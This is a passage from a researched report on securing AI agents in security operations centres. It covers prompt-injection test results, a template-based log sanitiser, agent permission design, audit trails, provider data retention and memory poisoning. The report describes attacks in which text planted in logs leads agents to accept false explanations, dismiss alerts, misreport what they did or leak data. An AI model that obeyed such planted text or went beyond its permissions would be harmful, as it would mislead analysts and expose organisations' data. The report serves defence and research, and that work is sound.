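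These rates are far lower than those of a year earlier. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an older Gray Swan benchmark in which an attacker broke through Opus 4.5 in 33.6% of cases within ten attempts and 63% within 100, which was a good result at the time.

Adaptive attacks on the newer models give less reassuring results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports both fixed and adaptive tests. The fixed test used 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Anthropic warns, citing Nasr and colleagues, that fixed tests can give a false sense of security, so it also reports results from an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. This attacker made 200 attempts at each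 scenario. The table shows the results for models with extended reasoning switched on, with and without "probes", a guardrail that inspects tool results before the model acts on them.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken at least once, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
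| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well, since they rarely know the exact task and can't make 200 attempts unnoticed. The probes clearly help, so a guardrail can work much better than the ones in LogJack did. Even so, a determined attacker eventually succeeded in nearly every scenario.

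In the Fable 5.1 test, a filter for dangerous cybersecurity content sent about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered them instead. All the successful attacks without probes were on Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. This comparison may make Fable 5.1 look more resistant than it is, because the filter could have diverted the most aggressive texts. A SOC's logs are full of the sort of content that might trigger such a filter, so a SOC that chose a new model for its resistance could have an older one reading much of the evidence.

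Opus 5's results depend heavily on the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded against it in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's protections in place, even though OpenAI had acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. The coding attacker succeeded in 91% of its attempts on Opus 5 without probes, but this doesn't contradict the browser result because the tasks and protections were different. Opus 5 again had no failures with full protection in Anthropic's September browser test, but that test reused attacks that testers had first developed against the older Opus 4.7. The result shows that those attacks no longer work, but it is weaker evidence about attacks written for Opus 5.

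None of these tests measures whether a model will accept a false explanation of an alert, which is the mistake an analyst assistant most needs to avoid. Gray Swan's fixed test counts harmful actions such as leaking private data, destroying files or making payments, and a model can refuse all of those and still be misled about an alert. Gemini 4 models came top of Gray Swan's tracker, yet Gemini 4 still accepted some of Canale's cover stories, which need not contain any instruction for a trained model to ignore. iAfrica quotes Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, as saying that attackers increasingly use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. Such passages would be harder to spot in logs than in an email, because logs already contain a lot of similar text.

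### Replacing everything an outsider wrote

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues built against their own attack, doesn't need to judge whether a text is malicious. It replaces whatever an outsider could have written, harmless or not, before the agent reads it. Most of the work takes place before the agent goes into service:

1. A crawler lists the application's pages, forms and other entry points. The defenders can add any that it missed.
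2. A program sends requests to all of them with a unique marker word, the canary, in every field that a visitor could fill in.
3. The software collects all the resulting logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the canary. Any record that contains it is one that an outsider can write to.
4. A language model derives a template for each of these records. For a failed login, the template separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary, such as the time and the username. The software labels the parts where the canary appeared as untrusted.
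5. Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares each record with the templates before passing it on. It replaces every untrusted part with a placeholder such as "User#12".

An attacker can't interfere with the templates, because the defenders make them from their own test requests. To handle unusual input, the software replaces the canary with several random strings of printable characters before the language model writes a template, then checks that the template fits them all. The same username always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still tell that one account failed to log in 50 times. The original logs stay intact for people to read.

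The setup produced 84 templates for the social network application, 12 for the hotel booking application and 132 for the online shop. When the researchers repeated attacks that had previously succeeded 90% of the time, none worked. This is stronger evidence than a classifier stopping every attack would be, because rewording the text doesn't help if the agent never receives it. An attacker would have to find a field that the setup had missed, and defenders have the advantage there because they can read the application's source code and the attacker usually can't.

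AIOpsShield changes only records that match a template, so an outsider's text in any other record still reaches the agent. For example, a software update could add an error message that no template covers. AIOpsShield also gives no protection if an attacker tampers with the agent's tools or its other sources of information.

Pasquini and colleagues assume that defenders can list the kinds of record an application produces, that the records have a regular structure, and that text from users contributes little to finding faults. The first assumption is reasonable for one application that the defenders can test freely. It is harder to meet in a SOC, which collects logs from dozens of products that other companies write and update. The researchers tested the third assumption by running an agent three times on each of 12 tasks. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs with the original telemetry and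 17 of 36 with placeholders in place of users' text.

That difference is negligible, but the test was narrow. All 12 tasks came from two kinds of fault, a wrongly configured network port and an unregistered database user, and neither depended on anything a visitor had typed. The agent also failed five of the tasks every time with the original telemetry, so placeholders couldn't make those results any worse. The experiment supports the premise for ordinary operations work. The researchers point out that some applications need untrusted text, such as answering questions about a set of documents. They also expect their attack to transfer readily to AI systems in SOCs. Their defence will be harder to apply there, because the outsider's text is often what the analyst is investigating.

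### A database attack without the attacker's words

The blocked request to the online shop shows what a SOC would lose. If the software replaced every client-supplied value in the record, the model would receive something like this:

| Field | In the log | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Block | Block |
| Rule that matched | shop-sql-injection | shop-sql-injection |
| Client address | 203.0.113.24 | 203.0.113.24 |
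| Path | /products | Path#3 |
| Query string | id=10 AND 1=1 | Query#7 |
| Match details | SQL injection in the query string; matched text "10", "AND", "1" | SQL injection in the query string; Text#9 |
| User-Agent header | A browser name, then the false claim of an approved test | Useragent#8 |

The false claim is gone, and the model can still report that the firewall blocked a suspected database attack from a particular address. If the same user agent appears with ten other addresses, the repeated placeholder will show that.

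But the model can no longer identify what the attacker was trying to do. The original query is a simple probe that checks whether the database will run an added condition. A query that tried to copy the customer table would deserve a faster response, but its placeholder wouldn't show the difference. The model also can't recognise a false alarm, such as a customer's search that happened to resemble a database command. It can't detect that two queries are nearly identical either, because changing one character produces a new placeholder.

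The loss is greater when the firewall misses an attack. No rule matches, the action is "Allow", and the query string may be the only sign of the attack. If the query string is replaced, the record looks like an ordinary visit to the shop, so hiding the text would protect the model from manipulation but also keep it from finding the intrusion.

A SOC can recover some of the lost information with ordinary code that checks the query for database keywords, unusual length and known attack patterns, and gives the model only the results as fixed labels. The model's input would then show that an allowed request contained a database command, without including any of the attacker's text. This suits routine alerts, where a few facts are enough to decide the next step. But the code can report only the patterns its developers included, so an analyst facing a new kind of attack would still need to read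 the original text, or have a model read it in a system designed on the assumption that the text might mislead it.

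## Whose permissions should the model use, and how narrow should they be?

A SOC that lets a model read text written by attackers has to expect that some of it will mislead the model, so it needs to limit what the model can access. The model can use the permissions of the analyst using it or have its own account, but either option can give it far too much access.

### Borrowing the analyst's permissions

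With on-behalf-of access, the model acts with the permissions of the signed-in user. Security Copilot works this way when an analyst asks it a question. According to Microsoft, the analyst needs two kinds of role. A Security Copilot role lets the analyst open the product but gives no access to security data. A separate role in each data service determines what the assistant can fetch. An analyst with only the Security Copilot role can start a session but can't ask about Sentinel incidents without also having a role such as Microsoft Sentinel Reader.

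Microsoft says Security Copilot "doesn't go beyond the access you have". This stops a junior analyst from using the assistant to read restricted logs, but it does little to restrain an assistant whose user can read everything. If a junior analyst and a Global Administrator, who controls the organisation's whole Microsoft environment, both ask about the blocked request to the online shop, the same planted sentence reaches the model in both sessions, but the model can fetch much more data in the administrator's session. The attacker can't choose who asks, but can wait for an administrator to do so while the sentence remains in the log.

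Such sessions are easy to create because Global Administrators and Security Administrators automatically get owner access to Security Copilot. Microsoft warns customers not to make someone a Security Administrator just so they can use the assistant.

An organisation can also limit the assistant's own permissions. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in November that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and that many jobs would need fewer. Graeber's *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* explains that in Microsoft's Entra identity service, an agent acting for a user can do only what its own permissions and the user's roles both allow. If the agent may read alerts and mail, and the user may read alerts and manage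 devices, the agent can only read alerts. The agent's own permissions still limit it when the user is an administrator.

### Giving the agent its own account

On-behalf-of access needs a signed-in user, but an agent triggered by an alert may not have one. Such agents need their own credentials. SANS Institute's *AI Beyond Prompts* (2026) cites a survey in which 74% of organisations already ran agents that needed their own credentials.

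Security Copilot's Security Alert Triage Agent is an example. It grew out of an agent for phishing emails and now also handles some cloud and identity alerts. Microsoft recommends creating an agent identity during setup, which is a separate account with its own permissions and audit trail. For cloud alerts, this identity needs permission to read Security Copilot, read basic security data and manage alerts, with the data scope set to Defender for Cloud, Microsoft's cloud security product. For phishing alerts, it needs two more permissions, to read the details and the contents of emails. A team that wants the agent only for cloud alerts can therefore deny it access to staff email.

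Permission to manage alerts is write access. The agent uses it to close alerts it considers false, so an attacker who plants text can still end an investigation, even with this narrow set of permissions.

The other option is to connect an existing user account, whose permissions the agent inherits. Microsoft advises using a dedicated account with as few permissions as possible. But it also recommends a long expiry date, because the agent stops if its authentication lapses. The account can't use Privileged Identity Management, Microsoft's service for granting roles temporarily, so its access is permanent in practice. Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents* requires customers to assign an existing user account to agents built by other companies, and to get a Global Administrator's approval if those agents use data from Microsoft's products.

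An agent with its own identity can still have broad access. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* describes a flaw in AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, that let researchers at Zenity Labs steal an agent's temporary credentials with a single prompt. The default role behind those credentials was so broad that the researchers could also reach other agents in the same account and region, including stored conversations. AWS blocked this way of stealing the credentials by February 2026, but the excessive permissions remained until at least September.

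In Entra, an organisation creates agents from a "blueprint", which holds the credentials they use. Permissions are assigned to each agent's own identity. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) warns that someone who compromises a blueprint's credentials may affect every agent created from it. Microsoft limits the damage by barring agents from certain highly privileged roles.

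An administrator can also mistake a list of permissions for a list of enforced limits. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* says that Entra displays each Copilot Studio agent's permitted connections no matter where the agent runs, but enforces them at runtime only in Microsoft Teams. A team should test a limit by having the agent attempt something it forbids.

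AWS is also moving towards separate identities. At its annual conference in early December 2026, it announced IAM for Agents, which, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026), will give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. This is compatible with Garman's rule about employees, since an agent can have its own identity and still be limited to the permissions of the person it works for.

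### Colleagues who can see too much

Even without an attacker, both arrangements can show data to people who shouldn't have it. When an analyst shares a Security Copilot session, Microsoft checks that the recipient can use Security Copilot but doesn't check that they can read the underlying data. A colleague with no access to device records can therefore read an answer based on them, along with every other prompt and response in the session. The link works only for people the analyst chooses, so the analyst has to remember what the session contains when choosing them.

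When an agent runs under its own identity, its reports can reveal anything it was able to read. Microsoft therefore requires anyone viewing the triage agent's results to have at least the agent's permissions. An organisation that gives an agent broad access may end up giving the agent's supervisors broad access too.

### What the audit trail shows

After an incident, investigators need to know whether a person or an agent acted, and on whose authority. Graeber shows how much work this can take under on-behalf-of access. When an agent sent an email for a user in a test, the mail log named the user and gave an identifier for the agent, but the network address belonged to Microsoft.

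Graeber found the real address by matching the event to a second log, which records calls to Microsoft's programming interface. A third log, of sign-ins, contained the agent's name and the permissions it had received. No field directly recorded that the agent was acting for a person, so Graeber inferred this from two fields. A SOC that kept only the mail log would have known that an agent was involved but not where the request came from.

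An agent's activity is easier to separate from people's when it acts under its own identity, because Entra puts its sign-ins in a different table. But the sign-in won't show who, if anyone, asked the agent to act. The records may also have gaps. *Operational Notes on Microsoft Security Copilot Agents in Defender XDR*, a practitioner's forum post from 2026, reports no activity under the Threat Hunting Agent's identity while that agent was running. It also reports that one of Defender's activity tables contained events from only two of the Security Copilot agents. These are one person's observations of products that change often, but a SOC can repeat the checks in an afternoon.

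AWS can mark an agent's calls when they pass through one of its managed MCP servers. According to AWS, the server's name then appears in three fields of the CloudTrail record and replaces the caller's network address. Customers have to turn on data event logging to get these records. If the agent runs a command directly instead, the record has no such mark.

Microsoft recommended in July 2026 that each log record include the agent's identity, the role it used, the limits on that role, the data it reached, what it did, when, and for which user. It also recommended a shared identifier to connect the records of each step. A log of only the model's answers cannot replace these records, because a misled model may misreport its actions.

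### What can a hijacked session reach?

The table compares the two arrangements.

| | On-behalf-of access | Agent identity |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants the access | The user, within limits set by administrators | An administrator, during setup |
| Use without a person | Only after a user has signed in | Can start by itself |
| What the logs can show | The user and the agent, if the team joins several logs | The agent, but not necessarily who asked it to act |
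| What planted text can reach | Whatever that user can reach through the assistant | Whatever the agent can reach, on every run |
| How access becomes too broad | The user has a broad role | The agent gains permissions as its job grows |

On-behalf-of access suits an assistant that answers analysts' questions, because different analysts may have access to different data. Automatic triage needs an agent identity, and there is good reason to give it narrower permissions than an analyst's role, because an attacker can start a triage agent by setting off an alert and may do so when nobody is watching.

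Keeping the model's permissions narrow takes continuing work. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the task only involves reading. When the team later wants the agent to fix what it finds, the team adds write access without redesigning the role. Each change seems small, and nobody checks whether the agent still needs all its permissions.

### Narrowing access one limit at a time

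AWS advises customers to assume that an agent could use every permission it has, and to ask how much harm that would do. A team can reduce the potential harm by limiting which data sources, tables, rows and time range the agent can query, which operations it can perform, how many queries it can run and how long its credentials last.

The broadest limit is on which data sources an agent can read. The triage agent, for example, can read Defender for Cloud but not the mail system. Within a source, a policy can restrict an agent to one table and to specific operations on it. A sample policy in AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* covers one table of customer records and permits only fetching an item and running a query. The agent can't change or delete anything in the table, or read the whole table in one operation.

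The same policy limits the rows. In AWS's example, sales and finance staff use the same agent but must not see each other's records:

1. The user signs in, and the identity service issues a digitally signed token that includes the user's department.
2. The agent passes the token to AWS's credential service. The service verifies the signature and returns temporary credentials tagged with the department.
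3. The agent queries the table with those credentials. AWS compares the tag with the first part of each requested record's key, which contains a department, and refuses the request if they differ.

The agent's own role has no access to the table, and the agent can't change the department without invalidating the signature. If planted text causes the model to request finance records on behalf of a sales employee, AWS refuses the query. A SOC could restrict access by business unit or cloud account in the same way.

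Limiting an agent to logs from a particular period usually takes more work, because permission systems seldom have a setting for the age of data. But CloudTrail's stored log files are in folders arranged by account, region and date, so a policy can name the folders for the days around an alert. The software has to write a new policy for each alert, which it can attach as an AWS session policy when it requests temporary credentials. The agent then gets only the permissions that both its role and the session policy allow, so the session policy can't give it any that its role lacks.

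A permission to run a query rarely limits how many queries the agent can run. AWS warns that an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds, so the tool that runs the queries should count them and cap the data each one searches. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* reports that AWS customers will be able to set a budget that blocks further requests to a model. That budget limits the bill for the model, but the log service may charge separately for searches.

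Short-lived credentials limit the damage if somebody steals them. The credentials in AWS's department example last 15 minutes. AWS (2025) also introduced temporary access for outside products, including some from the security vendors Rapid7 and SentinelOne, so customers don't have to create permanent roles for them. But short lifetimes do much less against planted text, because a hijacked agent is still running and can get new credentials when the old ones expire. Fifteen minutes is also enough time for thousands of calls.

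### Why the limits belong outside the prompt

Writing all these limits into the model's instructions is quick but not enough, according to guidance that SANS Institute and AWS published in September 2026. Its lead writers were Gee Rittenhouse, who oversees several AWS security products, and Eric Johnson, a SANS fellow. As Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports, they warn that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden" and conclude that "the model is never the control".

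One recommendation is to apply the user's permissions when software retrieves the data, using the company's existing access system, and to filter the results before the model receives them. If a person can't open a record in the ordinary application, an agent acting for them shouldn't be able to either. Once a restricted record is in the prompt, keeping it out of the answer depends partly on the model's behaviour, which text planted by an attacker may have changed.

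This is expert advice from a company that sells such controls, not an experimental result. But Shah's LogJack tests support it, because some models still copied planted commands after being told not to execute fixes. If the agent's account had lacked the permissions those commands needed, the commands would have failed no matter how often the model issued them.

Filtering in the agent's own code is better than an instruction but still fragile. The agent can read everything, and the code adds a condition such as "sales records only" to each query. AWS calls this a single point of failure, because a bug or a manipulated query could expose the full dataset. AWS's permission system can't inspect such filters in Bedrock Knowledge Bases, its document search service, so the AWS example applies them in code. For stricter isolation, AWS suggests a separate collection of documents for each department.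 A SOC whose assistant searches old incident reports may face the same choice.

Some limits, such as the number of queries per alert, can't be set through a data store's permissions. A policy check can enforce them instead, using ordinary code outside the model to allow, block or escalate each proposed tool call. Rittenhouse and Johnson call "default-deny" in this check the most critical design pattern for agent security. It means that the check refuses any call that no rule allows. They name two existing systems for writing such rules, Cedar and Open Policy Agent.

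A policy check works only if the agent can't bypass it. On AWS, a customer can write a rule that forbids deletions through a managed MCP server but still lets a developer delete files by hand. AWS points out that if the developer's agent can also run shell commands, it can use the developer's credentials to delete the same files without triggering the rule. To prevent this, the team has to remove the shell tool or narrow the permissions of the role the agent uses.

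### A read-only role for triaging audit-log alerts

Suppose the online shop wants an agent to triage alerts based on its CloudTrail audit log. The agent starts when the SIEM raises an alert, so it has its own identity. The shop could allow it to:

- read the alert and earlier alerts about the same user or software account;
- query CloudTrail records for the cloud account named in the alert, starting 24 hours before the alert;
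- look up which team owns the user or software account and what it is for;
- run at most 30 queries per alert, with a cap on the data each one searches;
- use credentials that expire after 15 minutes;
- return a proposed verdict and the IDs of the records that support it, which other software adds to the alert as a comment.

The numbers are starting points that the shop would adjust after seeing what ordinary investigations need. Everything else is off limits, and the table lists the most important denials.

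| The agent cannot | What enforces this | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Close an alert or lower its severity | SIEM permissions | A cover story could end the investigation before anyone saw the alert |
| Read stored files, databases or password stores | Cloud permissions | Planted text could send the agent to customer records or keys that it doesn't need |
| Read mail or application logs | Permissions on each table | These logs can contain personal data and more text from outsiders |
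| Change logs or stop logging | Cloud permissions | A hijacked agent could remove evidence of the intrusion |
| Create credentials, change permissions or take on another role | Cloud permissions | The agent could escape all the other limits |
| Send data outside the organisation | Network rules | A hijacked agent could send out secrets it found in the logs |
| Run commands or code | The agent has no such tool | Commands could avoid the query tool's limits |
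| Write to a memory that later runs will read | The agent has no such tool | One planted sentence could affect the judgement of later alerts |

The denial on credentials guards against letting an agent add credentials to a blueprint, a mistake that is easy to overlook. An agent identity should never have that permission, because one hijacked agent could then create a way into others. In another test investigation, Red Canary, the security company that published Graeber's article, traced a suspicious action to an agent that had it.

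The ban on sending data out follows from the SANS and AWS guidance, in which Rittenhouse and Johnson warn against giving one agent all three of sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent that reads logs already has sensitive data and untrusted content, so it must not be able to communicate with the outside world. The shop should also display the agent's comments as plain text, since a link in a comment could carry data out when an analyst clicks it.

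An attacker with a stolen account might write a false explanation in the user agent string, which CloudTrail records. The text could describe the attacker's actions as an approved migration and tell the reader to confirm this in a file of customer records. If the triage agent believes the text and requests the file, AWS denies the request because this role doesn't allow it. The denial can raise another alert, because a triage agent has no reason to open customer files. But the agent may also accept the migration story and propose that the original alert is harmless, which its permissions allow.

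The role is stricter than that of Microsoft's triage agent, which closes alerts itself. This takes more staff time, because a person has to close every harmless alert. The shop still saves much of the time spent searching and reading, and each mistaken verdict stays in the queue, where somebody may notice it.

### Is read-only access safe?

For any agent that reads untrusted content, AWS recommends read-only access with as few permissions as possible. That would have prevented the DNS changes in Ghostjacking. But making access read-only doesn't limit which data the agent can read. AWS's general ReadOnlyAccess policy covers many of its services, so an agent with only that policy might read far more than logs.

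Read access can also give an attacker a way to act. If a hijacked agent reveals a working password or token from the logs, the attacker can do whatever that credential permits, which may include changing systems. Removing secrets before the model reads the logs therefore helps prevent unauthorized changes as well as leaks.

Read permissions can be more dangerous together than each seems alone. Microsoft gives the example of an agent connected to email, files, tickets and source code, which can combine information in ways that nobody approved as a whole. In a SOC, an intruder could use a list of unpatched servers and a log of when staff are away to decide what to attack and when.

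Queries also cost money. If a log service charged $5 for each terabyte searched, one search of a 10-terabyte store would cost $50, and a thousand such searches would cost $50,000. Planted text could lead an agent to search the whole history repeatedly, or the agent could do so by mistake. The searches might also slow the SIEM down for analysts during a real incident. According to ITPro, Garman said customers often tell him that unpredictable costs prevent them from deploying an agent.

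Read-only access is worth having because it stops the agent from changing systems directly, but it doesn't make the model's conclusions correct. In Canale's tests, models dismissed real attacks even without planted text, and an analyst who trusts a wrong verdict can do the damage that the agent has no permission to do. A SOC therefore still needs limits on the data the agent can read and a way to check its verdicts.

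### When an investigation needs more

Narrow access can make an investigation miss evidence, because investigators can't know in advance what they will need. An intruder may have entered three weeks before the first alert, or used one cloud account to reach another. The shop's triage agent can read only one account and about a day of records, so it would miss both.

In *Minimizing Permissions for Cloud Forensics*, Hall (2026) describes the same conflict for human investigators. Organisations often settle for limited data and leave incidents unresolved, or grant full administrator access in an emergency. Others ask their cloud engineers to fetch the data, which causes delays and misunderstandings. Hall proposes a separate cloud account for investigations, with expiring credentials and narrow roles that give access to other accounts. Hall writes for Darktrace, a security vendor, but these measures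 use ordinary features of the major clouds.

An agent can use a similar arrangement:

1. The agent identifies the data it lacks by cloud account, table and dates.
2. An analyst compares the request with the alert, then approves, narrows or refuses it.
3. Software outside the model issues credentials for the approved data only.
4. The credentials expire, and the agent returns to its normal role.

Microsoft recommends this kind of temporary elevation for agents, and warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. The expiry time also matters. Hall's sample AWS commands request credentials that last 12 hours, which suits a person examining a disk but is far longer than an agent needs if it finishes its work in minutes.

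The request for access is the weak point because the model writes it after reading the attacker's text, so the reason it gives may come from the attacker. In the AIOpsDoom demonstration, the agent added an accurate version number to a false diagnosis, and a request for access could contain equally convincing details. The analyst should therefore judge whether the alert justifies access to the requested data, and give little weight to the model's argument. It may be easy to approve more logs from a related account, but a request for the password store would itself be suspicious.

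Too many requests would make approval meaningless. A SOC with 100 alerts a day could manage five requests for more data. If half the alerts led to a request, tired analysts would probably approve them without reading them, and the SOC would do better to widen the model's normal role slightly.

Hall also suggests labelling the resources relevant to an investigation and letting the investigator's role read only those. This works for an agent as long as the agent can't apply the labels itself.

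The agent can also hand a difficult case to an analyst who already has broad access. The agent then needs no extra permissions, but the analyst may well ask an on-behalf-of assistant to continue the search. Any planted text then reaches a model with the analyst's permissions, which may be much wider than the triage agent's. The limit on the assistant's own permissions matters most in these cases, because an attacker is most likely to have written part of the evidence in them.

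## What data should the model see, and where may that data go?

Narrow permissions limit which records a model can fetch. But once the model has a record, its contents can reach the company that runs the model, another customer of the same service, a later investigation or an address an attacker controls. A SOC can reduce this risk by removing sensitive values before the model reads them and by controlling what data goes to each destination.

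### What the logs give away

Logs can contain working passwords and access tokens, as well as personal data such as names, sign-in times and customers' searches. They can also contain server names and internal addresses, which can help an intruder navigate the network.

Records of open investigations need particular care. According to Microsoft, Security Copilot can read alerts about suspected insiders and material collected for legal cases, if an administrator allows it. An employee who found out about such an alert could destroy evidence before anyone asked for it.

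A model rarely needs all of this. To triage an alert about a stolen token, for example, it needs the account that used the token and the time of use, but not the token itself.

### Between customers and business units

A security company that monitors several customers' systems can keep each customer's logs in a separate store, or keep all the logs in one store and filter every query by customer. A large organisation has the same choice for its business units.

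If each customer's data is in a separate store, the software opens that store with credentials that work nowhere else, so a faulty query can't return another customer's records. A shared store costs less to run and makes it easy to check whether one address attacked several customers. But every query, search index and cache has to filter by customer correctly. Row-level permissions in the data store are safer than a filter in the agent's code, though they don't protect copies held elsewhere.

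Caches can leak one customer's data to another, and this risk is easy to overlook. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that stores each answer under the text of the question. When two customers ask about their "recent project status", the second receives the first one's answer. The software doesn't query the database again, so the database permissions aren't checked for the second customer. Including the customer's identity in the cache key prevents the leak.

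Several commercial AI services have had leaks of this kind. In June 2025, the project management company Asana found a bug in its MCP server that could have shown customers' data to users in other organisations. UpGuard (2025) reports that Asana took the server offline to investigate, and that no outside attacker had caused the problem. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that the exposed data could have included tasks, comments and uploaded files, and that Asana estimated the bug affected about 1,000 customers.

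In January 2025, a customer of the accounting software company Sage asked its AI assistant for recent invoices and reportedly received data from other customers' accounts. Sage took the assistant offline for several hours, according to Landymore's *Accounting Firm's AI Caught Telling Customers About Each Others' Financial Records*. The company called the issue minor and said the assistant had shown "unrelated business information", but no invoices, to very few customers.

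Neither leak needed an attacker or involved security logs. Attackers can also exploit features that organisations share on purpose. Tenable (2026) found that instructions planted in a shared Google canvas assistant could copy data from a user in another organisation to somewhere the attacker could read it.

Filters can also fail inside one organisation. A bug made Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat process draft and sent emails labelled confidential, despite rules meant to prevent this. Microsoft said nobody gained access to information they couldn't already see, according to The News International's *Microsoft Copilot bug exposes confidential emails to AI*.

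It is therefore better to give each customer a separate store, index and cache, because one missed filter in a shared system could expose a competitor's or a victim's records. Ordinary code can still search each store for a suspicious address and report only the number of matches. Business units that share analysts may reasonably share a store. In either case, the SOC can test the separation by putting a unique marker in one customer's data and checking whether it appears in another customer's session.

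### With the model provider

Unless a SOC runs the model on its own machines, each prompt goes to a provider, including any log entries in it. The terms differ between providers, and sometimes between models from the same provider. The table summarises the main terms for AWS's Bedrock model service, Google's Gemini models on its agent platform, and Security Copilot.

| | AWS Bedrock | Google's Gemini models | Microsoft Security Copilot |
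|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Retained data stays in the region that handles the request | Cached data stays in the chosen location, unless the customer uses the global endpoint | Storage is in the customer's home region; the customer chooses where processing happens |
| Retention | None for many models; up to 30 days for some | Caches last up to 24 hours; some customers' prompts also go into abuse logs | Sessions last as long as the subscription, unless deleted |
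| Training | Model makers can't see prompts or answers | Only with the customer's permission | Never for the underlying OpenAI models; shared data can help build Microsoft's security models |
| Human review | By AWS, for models whose makers require it | Authorised employees may read flagged prompts | By Microsoft, if data sharing is on |

On AWS, how long data is kept can depend on the model. AWS's *Data retention* lists Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as models that customers can use only if they accept retention for up to 30 days and possible review by AWS. Claude Opus 4.8 has no such requirement. If a customer has set retention to zero, AWS blocks requests to the Fable models, and an organisation can enforce that setting on all its accounts. A SOC may therefore have to choose between using a newer model and having AWS keep no copies of its data, although AWS grants exceptions to some customers.

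Security work may also attract more review than other work. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, human reviewers may read Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic flagged by an automatic classifier, while for most OpenAI models AWS retains only the flagged traffic. Prompts full of attack traffic seem more likely than most to be flagged, so the retained records could include some of the SOC's most sensitive cases.

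Google's terms also depend on the model. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says that for OpenAI's flagship models, Google by default logs prompts, files and responses in the United States for up to 30 days. A European SOC that chose the platform for its regional storage could easily miss this. Customers can apply for zero retention, but an existing approval from OpenAI doesn't carry over.

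For Security Copilot, the most important setting is data sharing. An older Microsoft page, which uses the product's former name, Copilot for Security, describes sharing as on by default. Bennett (2026), in *Microsoft Security Copilot*, recommends turning off both sharing options unless the organisation has a documented reason to use them. With sharing on, Microsoft staff may read prompts and responses, and copies may leave the customer's region. The promise not to train OpenAI's models on shared data doesn't rule out Microsoft using it to develop its own security models.

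Deleting a session doesn't remove every copy of its data. Microsoft makes the session's data inaccessible after 30 days, but logs containing the same data can remain for up to 90 days. The product is outside Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, although Microsoft stores data in the EU for European customers who don't share data.

These terms change quickly. In June 2026, AWS required customers of certain models to let it share their data with the model's maker. By November it had replaced that requirement with review by its own staff. A SOC should recheck the terms whenever it changes its model, region or features, and enforce its choices through settings where it can.

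### Between cases

Many agents keep a memory so they don't start every task from scratch. After each session, software stores selected facts or a summary, and before the next one it retrieves the entries that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. In a SOC, this could save an agent from investigating the same harmless backup job every night. But a false explanation that an attacker writes into a log can also enter the memory and influence later cases after the log entry is gone.

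Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues measured this in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), using assistants that remember facts about their users. The attacker could only plant text in a document that the assistant read. The attack succeeded only if the text caused the assistant to store a false memory, the software retrieved that memory in a later conversation, and the model acted on it.

GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 false memories meant to influence an agent's actions. Once the software had retrieved a false memory, the agents did what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. When a separate program managed the memory, the attacks changed conversations in 41% to 74% of tests across all three steps.

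These were general assistants, so the rates don't transfer directly to a SOC. The attack is still a serious concern because a SOC agent reads hostile text all day, and its memory would store notes such as "this account runs approved migrations."

The risk also depends on how the memory is designed. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted text in one tool result and followed it through later tasks with five memory systems. All five were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Adapting the text to a particular system raised the attack's success by about 2% to 31%.

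They also distinguish two ways the text can survive. The original memory entry can persist, or the agent can act on it and write new entries that repeat the false claim. In the second case, deleting the original entry won't remove the false claim. *MemSecBench* (2026) also tests whether a system can remove a false memory without losing good ones, and gives an example of a memory becoming unsafe without an attacker. A temporary instruction loses its time limit when the software stores it, and becomes a permanent rule. A SOC could make the same mistake by storing "ignore the scanner tonight" as "ignore the scanner".

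Rewriting can also hide where a claim came from. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which memory systems kept a claim but dropped its source's limits on how to use it. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

The safest default is to start every case with an empty memory. Microsoft isolates each Security Copilot session this way. But a new session can still read old tickets and incident reports, including any summary a misled model wrote during an earlier investigation. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that anything an agent reads can affect what it stores, so guarding only the command that saves a memory isn't enough.

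If a SOC wants to reuse lessons between cases, an analyst can write or approve each note that records them. The note should include its author, an expiry date and the IDs of the records it is based on. If those records turn out to contain planted text, the SOC can then find every note that relied on them.

### At the output

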